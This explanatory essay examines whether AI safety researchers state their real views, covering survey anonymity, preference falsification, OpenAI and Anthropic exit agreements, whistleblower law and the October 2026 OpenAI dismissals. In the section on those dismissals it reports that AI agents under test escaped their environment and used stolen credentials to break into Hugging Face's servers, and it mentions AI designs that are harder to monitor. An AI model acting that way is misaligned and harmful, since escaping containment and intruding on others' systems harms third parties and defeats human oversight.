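# Do AI safety researchers say what they think? Candor, anonymity and strategic answers

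## What a candid answer is, and who is watching

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios reported the remark in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), along with replies from two Anthropic researchers who shared his worry.

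If Coxon is right, press interviews give too calm a picture of what researchers think. Critics whom Axios mentions in the same article say that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor the companies already in the lead, which would make the public picture too alarming. Both complaints concern candor, the agreement between what people say and what they believe. Nobody can inspect a belief directly, so anyone judging these complaints has to start with who is answering and who might read the answer.

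### A small field with few paymasters

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some do technical work, such as training models to act as their developers intend, studying how models work internally, or testing them for dangerous abilities. Others work on policy, law and advocacy. About 1,100 people did this full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical work. The true total is probably higher, because the count covers organizations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It misses, for instance, university researchers who do similar work under another label. Most of the 70 or so technical organizations had ten people or fewer.

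Some of the largest teams are at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates of their size depend on which staff are included. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Parmy Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a tally of about 373 people focused on safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their workforce, but doesn't define a safety role. The 2025 figure for full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about 85. Forty survey replies from "safety staff at the frontier companies" would therefore cover about a tenth of the population by the first count and nearly half by the second.

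Universities and government institutes pay some of the researchers outside the companies. Many of the rest rely on grants, and most of the grant money comes from one philanthropic organization, Coefficient Giving. The opening table of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of grantmakers, lists $409 million from Coefficient in 2025 and $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient's share is about 72 percent of the table's 2025 total, though Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another.

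Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and a researcher who applies elsewhere may still be seeking money from the same donor. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to become a large new funder in 2026, giving about $250 million, but the foundation owns a big stake in OpenAI. Funders also read what researchers publish. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called contrary to its values.

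### Anonymous and confidential answers

Whether an employer or a funder can trace an answer depends on how the surveyor collected it. Nobody, including the surveyor, can link an anonymous answer to a person, whereas the surveyor can link a confidential answer to a person but promises not to reveal who gave it. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference matters in a field this small because the surveyor may well be a respondent's former colleague or a future reviewer of their grant.

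Many of the quotations in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, are attributed statements, which are views published under the speaker's own name. Other remarks are credited only to "one respondent". The interviewer knows who that respondent is, so the remark is at best confidential rather than anonymous. Because there were only 17 interviewees and several are named, a well-connected reader might guess the speaker from the opinion alone. Re-identification, which means working out who gave an answer from details left in the data, can expose a respondent even when the surveyor promised confidentiality in good faith.

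### Why people report something else

Strategic responding means choosing an answer for its effect on readers or on the published result, whether or not it is true. It can raise or lower a risk estimate, which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A researcher who believes the risk is 5 percent might write 20, hoping that a higher median will help a bill to regulate AI. A colleague who believes it is 40 percent might also write 20, fearing that legislators will dismiss a field whose members say 40. Both answers are false, but their average is close to the 22.5 percent that candid answers would have given.

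Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, even without planning to. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Claiming to know the term well would have looked good, but 63 percent picked one of the two lowest options, so the bias cannot have been overwhelming there. What looks good also depends on the audience. Worrying about extinction may seem conscientious at a safety nonprofit and naive on an engineering team.

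The term "preference falsification" comes from Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted on the economics site Econlib, he defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". The public preference is the one the person actually conveys, and falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. An engineer falsifies her preference if she wants her company to slow down but tells a team meeting that she favors the launch date. So does an employee of a safety organization who thinks the danger is overblown but applauds a call for a pause.

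Strictly, "preference falsification" refers to misrepresenting what one wants, whereas a risk estimate is a belief. Kuran treats the two as closely related. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), he speaks of East Europeans "falsifying their preferences and falsifying their knowledge" under communism. For AI safety researchers, the term is useful in its broad sense of publicly stating a view one does not privately hold because of perceived social pressure.

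In Kuran's theory, each person who conforms adds to the pressure on everyone else, because others take the public display as a sign of what the group thinks. A regime, or a company consensus, can therefore appear to have strong support while most of the people who publicly support it privately dislike it. Once a few people speak out, others who were close to doing so join them, and opinion seems to change suddenly. Kuran uses this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents.

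The warnings of September 2026 only loosely fit the idea that researchers had been holding back their views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered warnings that nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, had issued within 72 hours, and remarked that many agreed with him as if they had been holding it in. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders had already said publicly, days before, that AI was entering a frightening phase.

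Kuran's own examples also give reason not to trust everything people say once many others have begun to speak out. When communism fell, a reporter went to Prague to look for Communists and could not find one. People who had built careers in the party now said they had only played along. Some of them had surely believed in it, but they were now under pressure to deny it. Kuran concedes that after such a change it is difficult to tell the sincere believers from the falsifiers. Similarly, a researcher who posts a warning in a week when all of his colleagues are posting warnings may be saying what he always thought, or may be going along with the new crowd.

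Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. Kuran describes friends who all agree to watch a film because each believes the others want to, when few or none of them do. In AI safety, most people on a research team might privately favor a slower pace while each assumes that few others do, and this mistake could last without anyone lying. The same could happen if most of them thought the risk was small and each assumed the others were terrified.

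*Big Picture AI Safety* contains hints of something like pluralistic ignorance. The interviewer met more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. The interviews also suggested that the field was more split than an outsider might infer, with many opinions that existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. Establishing pluralistic ignorance would take a survey that asks people both what they think and what they suppose their colleagues think.

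### Four kinds of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about researchers' beliefs comes from anonymous surveys, attributed estimates, signed letters and statements made after leaving.

In an anonymous survey, nobody should be able to see who gave which answer, so respondents risk only being re-identified. The bigger problem is who replies. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from 111. About ten of them were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. The gap is wide, but about ten people, mostly from one program, are a poor sample of a field of 1,100.

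Anyone, including the employer, can see who gave an attributed estimate, so the speaker risks a job, a grant or the respect of colleagues. Many people accept that risk. In reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said his employer did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Fortune (2026) noted that he posted in a personal capacity.

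These are serious things to say about one's employer, and they count against the idea that staff cannot speak. It is less clear whether they also rebut the charge of hype. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival, which he may well mean but has not been asked to do.

People who sign an open letter publicly put their names to someone else's words, and they mainly risk being associated with the cause and the other signers. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts that risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign the statement sincerely.

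People who speak after leaving a company do so as publicly as those who give an attributed estimate. Their old employer no longer pays them, but they risk losing unvested shares and future jobs, and possibly being sued. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he quit two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Other former employees have more to lose. Some have signed nondisclosure agreements, which forbid revealing confidential information. Nondisparagement agreements, like those OpenAI once put in its exit papers, go further and forbid criticizing a company even with true or public information.

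### Lying, keeping quiet and softening

Coxon accused senior people of softening their wording, not of lying. The difference matters because lying, silence and softened wording show up differently in the evidence.

A lie puts a false answer into the data. Kuran calls preference falsification a form of lying and distinguishes it from "simply going quiet". But his example from his own working life is closer to going quiet. Members of an economics department where he once worked voiced doubts about a hiring plan privately, and nobody raised them in the meeting.

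People who stay silent are missing from the data, which changes whom it represents. When people stay silent because they fear punishment, even though nobody has threatened them, this is called a chilling effect. But most silence has more ordinary causes. The 979 people who never answered Field's email were presumably busy or bored by surveys. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential safety organization that several interviewees criticized, and found nobody available. Silence leaves a gap in the evidence whatever the cause, and a surveyor can rarely tell one cause from another.

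A softened answer is still true, but it changes the reader's impression of what the researcher believes. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent could both honestly say, "There are real risks that we take seriously." Even "above 10 percent" gives only a lower bound. Anonymity does little to prevent this, because respondents can still answer a vague question vaguely. Asking for the probability of a specific event by a specific date helps more.

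### Views that have not settled

Researchers often don't have the definite private belief that all of this assumes, so there is nothing to compare their public answer with. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Zeteo quoted, wrote in the same week that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, though he found the pace of development terrifying. When the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewer asked about the arrival of human-level AI, the researcher Daniel Filan said that he could try to give numbers but that they would add little to what he had already said in words. Someone in that position may well give two different figures if pressed for one twice.

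Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* understood the same questions in somewhat different ways. Most took "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction; some talked about an AI takeover, others about permanent damage to society. The interviewer also asked people to give their own model of the world rather than defer to others, which can change a risk estimate considerably. A researcher might put the risk at 30 percent on her own reasoning and at 15 percent after allowing for smart colleagues who disagree with her, and both answers would be honest.

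Suppose a researcher says 30 percent over lunch and writes 8 percent on a form. The first number may be her own guess, before adjusting for other people's views, at the chance of any existential catastrophe this century. The second may be her all-things-considered estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years. It should be lower, because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe and ten years is only part of a century. To show that she was less than candid, a critic would need two different answers to the same question, given at about the same time, and even then she might have been unsure.

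## What contracts and the law let a researcher say

A researcher may want to share her views but have signed a contract that forbids it. Anyone who runs or reads a survey of AI safety researchers should therefore first check whether the respondents were legally free to answer. They are almost always free to say how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction, but questions about particular companies are riskier. For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them even to explain why they had skipped such a question.

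### Secrets and criticism

Employees usually sign a nondisclosure agreement when they join. It covers confidential information such as unreleased models, test results and security failures, whether it makes the company look good or bad. Companies tend to ask departing employees to sign a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, often in return for severance pay.

A former OpenAI employee explained in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, that nondisclosure agreements already forbid criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company. A nondisparagement clause therefore adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information, so the two agreements affect different survey questions.

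| Survey question | Could a nondisclosure agreement forbid the answer? | Could a nondisparagement agreement forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | No, unless the respondent explains the answer with inside information | No |
| Does OpenAI take safety seriously enough? | Only if the answer reveals inside information | Yes, if the answer is critical |
| Has your employer skipped a safety test it promised to run? | Yes, unless the facts are already public | Yes, if the answer is critical |
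| What will your employer's next model be able to do? | Yes | No |
| Have you signed an agreement not to criticize a company? | Yes, if the agreement is itself secret | No |

A nondisparagement agreement also skews survey results in the company's favor, because it blocks criticism but not praise. Suppose a company has 100 former employees, 40 of whom think its safety work is poor. Half of those 40 have signed a nondisparagement agreement and skip the question. The other 60 former employees think the safety work is fine, and they all answer because even those who have signed are free to say so. The survey then finds 20 critics among 80 answers, or 25 percent instead of 40.

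Nondisclosure agreements cover both alarming and reassuring facts, so they are more likely to make researchers' answers vague than to bias them in one direction. However, a company can always publish the reassuring facts itself. An anonymous answer can breach a contract just as a signed one can, though the company will have trouble finding out who gave it.

### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. It was then a nonprofit with no equity to withhold, so it had little leverage over them. Later it paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits, and from 2019 its legal documents made that equity depend on signing.

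The papers that new OpenAI employees signed said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity, the units they had already earned. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, so even a careful reader would probably not have been alarmed. Employees saw the actual document only when they left. It banned them from criticizing OpenAI for life and required them to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises would be liable for all the damages OpenAI suffered as a result.

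In at least two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee who refused the first version and hired a lawyer got a second version with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he could keep his units but not take part in future sales of them. OpenAI was private, and staff could sell their equity only at occasional events it organized, so units excluded from those events might be worth very little.

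Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leadership, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. The Decoder reported that he believed this would cost him equity worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million. He could tell the public that he no longer trusted the company's leaders, but a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still kept him from describing everything he had seen.

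The secrecy clause kept the arrangement out of public view until May 17, 2024, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) appeared in Vox. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, had both resigned that week, and Leike's first public explanation was two words long. Piper reported that she had seen the exit agreement and that former employees would violate it merely by acknowledging that it existed. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy.

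The agreement did not silence everyone. On the morning of the day Piper's article appeared, Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day. He apologized and acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, but said that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. Days later Vox published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that gave the company leverage over former employees through their equity. Business Insider also reported that Altman's signature was on incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. He may have signed them without reading the relevant passages. Jason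 Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the team had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke.

### The release and its gaps

Within a week of Piper's article, OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo probably kept his equity despite refusing. And it released former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual.

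The exception for mutual agreements has some logic, since in those the company also promises not to criticize the employee. But employees who can negotiate such a promise may well be senior, and senior people tend to know the most. OpenAI did not say how many agreements the exception covered.

The letters also left some questions open for the people who received them. Former employees compared them in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In some letters, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement, which is weaker than ending it. In another, it released someone who had worked there in 2017 from only the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation clauses. The secrecy clause still applied, so this person could now criticize OpenAI but believed they could not reveal that they had ever agreed not to. They asked the human resources department for permission to mention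 the agreement and got it. A more timid person might have stayed quiet.

A third former employee pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so it was unclear whether an email had legal force. They doubted that the agreement had ever been enforceable and had always assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They said money had played no part in their decisions, but signing had probably had some effect because people who work with AI companies want a reputation for keeping their word. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a clause can restrain people even if no court would uphold it, and that it may have the strongest effect on conscientious people.

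Former employees also disagreed about what the agreement covered. One clause forbade disparaging statements made to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A surveyor is a third party, so a respondent who wrote in a comment box that OpenAI is reckless would be taking a risk, though one who only ticked "20 percent" on a question about extinction would not. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treated a neighboring clause, on interfering with OpenAI's relationships, as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances. On that reading, even telling a pollster that governments should regulate AI companies more strictly might have been a breach. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships. His reading fits the quoted text better, because the text lists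 relationships with employees, suppliers and investors and has no general ban on hurting the business. The post's authors conceded that he might be right.

For surveys completed before late May 2024, contracts are a reason to doubt former OpenAI employees' stated views of OpenAI, especially if many of them skipped the question, but not their risk estimates.

### Canaries, and how to read silence

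*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out who was still bound, using an idea borrowed from warrant canaries. A US telecommunications company that receives a secret government demand for customer data may be forbidden to mention it, so some companies post a notice that they have never received such a demand and take it down if one arrives. Readers can infer the demand from the notice's removal, although the company never mentions it.

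The version for OpenAI differed slightly because nobody had posted a notice in advance. The authors compiled an incomplete list of former employees and invited anyone who was free to criticize the company to say so. If two colleagues say they are free, a third colleague's silence becomes more conspicuous. They estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, but only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. A footnote gives a total of seven who had said publicly that the terms did not bind them, including Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign.

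So few people replied that silence was almost no evidence that someone was bound. The method works only when nearly everyone who is free to speak says so. Suppose half of the people on such a list are free to speak, but only 2 percent of those announce it. A silent person's chance of being bound is then 50.5 percent, barely above the 50 percent one would have guessed without the list. If 90 percent of the free people had announced it, the chance would be about 91 percent.

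Later corrections show how easily people can misread former employees' silence. The original version named at least nine former employees in leading jobs in AI policy or safety evaluation, such as Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Three of the nine replied that they had never signed the agreement. A fourth, Beth Barnes of the evaluation organization METR, had signed but said that OpenAI had recently released her. Even people who were free to criticize OpenAI could have reasons to stay quiet. The former employee from 2017 had said nothing in public until the company gave permission to mention the agreement, and one commenter observed that people in policy jobs usually avoid criticizing particular companies so they don't seem partisan.

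Warrant canaries rely on the idea that a government can forbid speech more easily than it can compel a false statement. But another commenter noted that a private contract might be able to require speech, so a company could in theory write future agreements to get around canaries. It's hard to imagine a company suing someone for failing to lie on a forum, though, and the public outcry would probably hurt it more than the criticism.

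If a researcher says she is under no nondisparagement agreement, that is much better evidence that she can speak freely than silence would be. But she may still have secrets to keep, and she may still work for the company or want to.

### What other companies have promised

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used nondisparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on LessWrong to an allegation that the company had used secret nondisparagement agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had included the terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since June 1. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. According to McCandlish, Anthropic would not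 enforce the terms against people who raised concerns about safety.

These agreements covered fewer people than OpenAI's, and refusing to sign had milder consequences. Severance usually goes to people a company lets go, so an employee who resigned would often not have been offered an agreement. Someone who was offered one and refused to sign lost the severance package, not equity she had already earned. The similarity that matters most to a surveyor is that some people who had left each company had promised not to criticize it, and readers of their answers had no way to know.

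In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment on nondisparagement terms to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks from its models. The company promised not to use such terms in a way that discouraged people from publicly raising safety concerns about it, and to let people disclose the existence of any nondisparagement clause it did offer. The promise covers a former employee who says that Anthropic's models are unsafe, but one who thinks its lobbying is dishonest may not know whether the promise covers saying so. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so a surveyor would need to check the current version.

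Companies have said less about what current employees may do if they are worried. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024, and when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one to have published its full policy. Such a policy covers where employees can take a concern and the company's promise not to punish them for it, but it doesn't normally cover whether they may answer an outsider's survey. Many companies ask staff to get approval before they speak publicly about their work, and a cautious employee may assume that this includes answering a survey.

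The former employee who wrote about the limits of OpenAI's agreement also endorsed letting employees comment anonymously on their company's public commitments. The company would mark some of these commitments, such as a promise to pause development at a certain level of danger, and employees could attach caveats or contradictions for everyone to read. Outsiders could then test directly whether staff believe what their employer has promised.

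For now, most employees are still bound by a confidentiality agreement. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and that twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. The researchers deny mishandling the information in a letter quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

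### Reports and opinions in US law

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private employers, and in nearly every US state an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, including an opinion. Whistleblower laws make exceptions. Whether one of them would protect a survey respondent depends on what she must disclose, and to whom, to qualify.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of these laws written for frontier AI companies. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Companies may not punish these employees for reporting or make them sign contracts that prevent it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. According to Sayidali and colleagues' summary, a danger is catastrophic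 if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed which employees the law's whistleblower protections cover. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes many safety researchers but leaves out, for example, an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a problem. California's general whistleblower law covers that engineer, but only if she reports a suspected violation of law.

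Suppose a safety tester at a California company has reasonable grounds to believe that a particular model could help someone build a biological weapon. SB 53 protects her if she tells the attorney general. It does not protect her for telling a surveyor that she puts the chance of human extinction at 30 percent. Extinction would far exceed the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, but the surveyor is not one of the listed recipients, and a general forecast is not a report of a specific danger from her employer's activities.

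Other states offer less protection. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass stronger protections, call state law patchy. Most states protect only reports of legal violations. New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but these too must go to a supervisor or a public body.

A few other state laws come closer to protecting opinions. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. Connecticut lets employees of private companies sue if their employer punishes them for speech on matters of public concern, provided the speech does not interfere with their work. Either law might protect a survey answer that favors a pause in AI development. But legislators did not have such surveys in mind, and a respondent might have to go to court to find out whether she is protected. These laws also would not excuse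 her from keeping her employer's secrets.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from May 2025, would forbid employers to punish current and former employees and contractors for reporting security weaknesses that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters because many of the dangers that worry safety researchers involve no illegal act. An employee who won her case would get her job back, double her lost pay and compensation for her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

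The bill has the same limit as SB 53 for surveys. It protects information given to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. It would protect an engineer's email telling her manager that the company has no adequate response to a dangerous ability in its new model, but not the same sentence in a survey's comment box, which her employer could cite as its reason for firing her. Answers to a congressional committee's survey might be protected because they go to Congress, but the respondent would still have to describe a danger or a violation rather than give a probability.

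The limit exists because the sponsors wanted to protect disclosures to the federal government, not public debate. In Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), they complain that severance and nondisclosure agreements have a chilling effect on those disclosures.

The bill has made little progress on its own. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed it as in committee in July 2026. That June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December 2026. State protections could also change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that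 would override state AI laws for three years. If it passed, anyone relying on SB 53 would have to check whether its whistleblower rules survived.

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had broken it. If a company falsely assured investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities, an employee could tell the commission despite her nondisclosure agreement. The rule would not protect her if she told a surveyor the same thing or gave the surveyor her opinion of the company's culture.

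### The European rules

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to workers who report breaches of that act. A researcher in Paris or Dublin who has reasonable grounds to believe that her employer is breaking the AI Act can report it internally or to an authority. If her report qualifies, her employer cannot use a confidentiality clause to punish her for it.

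The directive goes further than the US laws by sometimes protecting people who go to the public, for example if they have already reported a breach and nobody acted, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. A published survey comment could conceivably qualify, but only if it contained information about a breach, which "I think there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe" does not. The directive does not cover researchers in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because the United Kingdom has left the EU and has its own law.

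A respondent who gives only her opinion has almost no specific legal protection in the United States or Europe. She usually needs no permission, though, because few contracts forbid a general opinion about AI. She is most exposed legally when she criticizes her employer to someone who is not an authority, as many surveys ask her to do.

### Checks to make before sending out a survey

1. Mark every question that names a company or that a respondent could answer only with inside knowledge. Put these in a separate, optional block so that someone who can't answer them can still give a risk estimate.
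2. Look up the current exit terms and reporting policies of the main employers, and note the date. If former employees will take part, ask in broad terms when they left, for example before or after May 2024, but only if the answer won't identify them.
3. On questions about companies, offer the option "I can't or would rather not answer". A separate box for "a contract forbids me to answer" would be more informative, but ticking it could itself breach a secret agreement.
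4. Tell respondents not to include confidential information, and explain that whistleblower laws probably don't cover their answers. Give them the contact details of an authority that can receive a protected report.
5. Ask an employment lawyer to read the questions, at least for California and the United Kingdom, where many of the respondents are likely to work.
6. When publishing, give the number of people who skipped each question about a company, and don't count them as satisfied.

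## How employers, funders and peers bend answers

Few contracts forbid a researcher to say how dangerous she thinks AI is, but she may still hesitate because her employer can dismiss her, a funder can reject her next application and her colleagues can stop taking her seriously. Employers, funders and colleagues don't all want the same answer. A company has an interest in discouraging criticism of itself, but a high risk estimate from its staff may embarrass it at some times and flatter it at others.

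### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluation organization METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By October 1, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI had dismissed both of them, as well as Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

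OpenAI first said that the three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). It gave a fuller account on October 9. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

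OpenAI did not name the documents, messages or rules involved. It said only that its work required a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The more specific accusations come from the researchers, who described what managers had told them and rumors they had heard. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered them one by one. They published the letter on October 8 and added details in posts on X.

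| Accusation | Where it comes from | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaked a story to The Information about new AI designs that are harder to monitor | Rumor | They were not the source and don't know who was. The story hurt their own effort to get companies to limit such designs. |
| Korbak communicated wrongly with METR | Korbak, who says OpenAI told him this in person and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation, and he tried to follow the ones it had. |
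| Balesni talked too much to outside safety organizations | Balesni, who says he heard it in his exit call | He kept executives, board members and his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |
| Wang opened an executive's email | Wang, who says this was the reason OpenAI gave her | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
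| The three had something to do with a shared board-level memo | Rumor | Nobody raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake. |

Outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI's vagueness is consistent with the accusations being a pretext, as Balesni says they were, but also with the company having a good case, since employers seldom publish the details of a dismissal and may face a lawsuit if they do. The three wrote in their letter that they had followed "the working norms of the time", which leaves open whether they broke written policy. Both sides could be telling most of the truth if the three broke a rule that many colleagues also broke and that OpenAI had not previously enforced.

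### How unclear rules silence people

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Wang wrote more bluntly on X that staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI rejected this. It gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff the day before the letter became public. The leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that OpenAI should support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. In its public statement, the company called the outcome deeply sad and praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

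Neither side said how many employees were afraid. The three had left OpenAI and knew the mood there only from friends, who may have been the people most upset. Managers are also badly placed to know, because employees who fear them are unlikely to tell them.

Fear of dismissal could keep employees from answering surveys. OpenAI did not announce exactly which act led to the dismissals, so a cautious employee has to avoid everything the three did that might have been the offense, including long conversations with outside safety organizations. If a researcher at one of those organizations sends her a survey, no rule forbids her to answer it, but she might estimate a 1 in 500 chance that answering would get her fired. If she has $1 million in unvested shares, the expected loss is $2,000, and the survey offers only a $50 gift card, so she would decline. Asking her manager for permission would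 be no safer, since it would show that she wanted to answer.

OpenAI may have treated the three fairly, but even a justified dismissal can have a chilling effect if colleagues can't tell the reason for it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would help whichever account is right.

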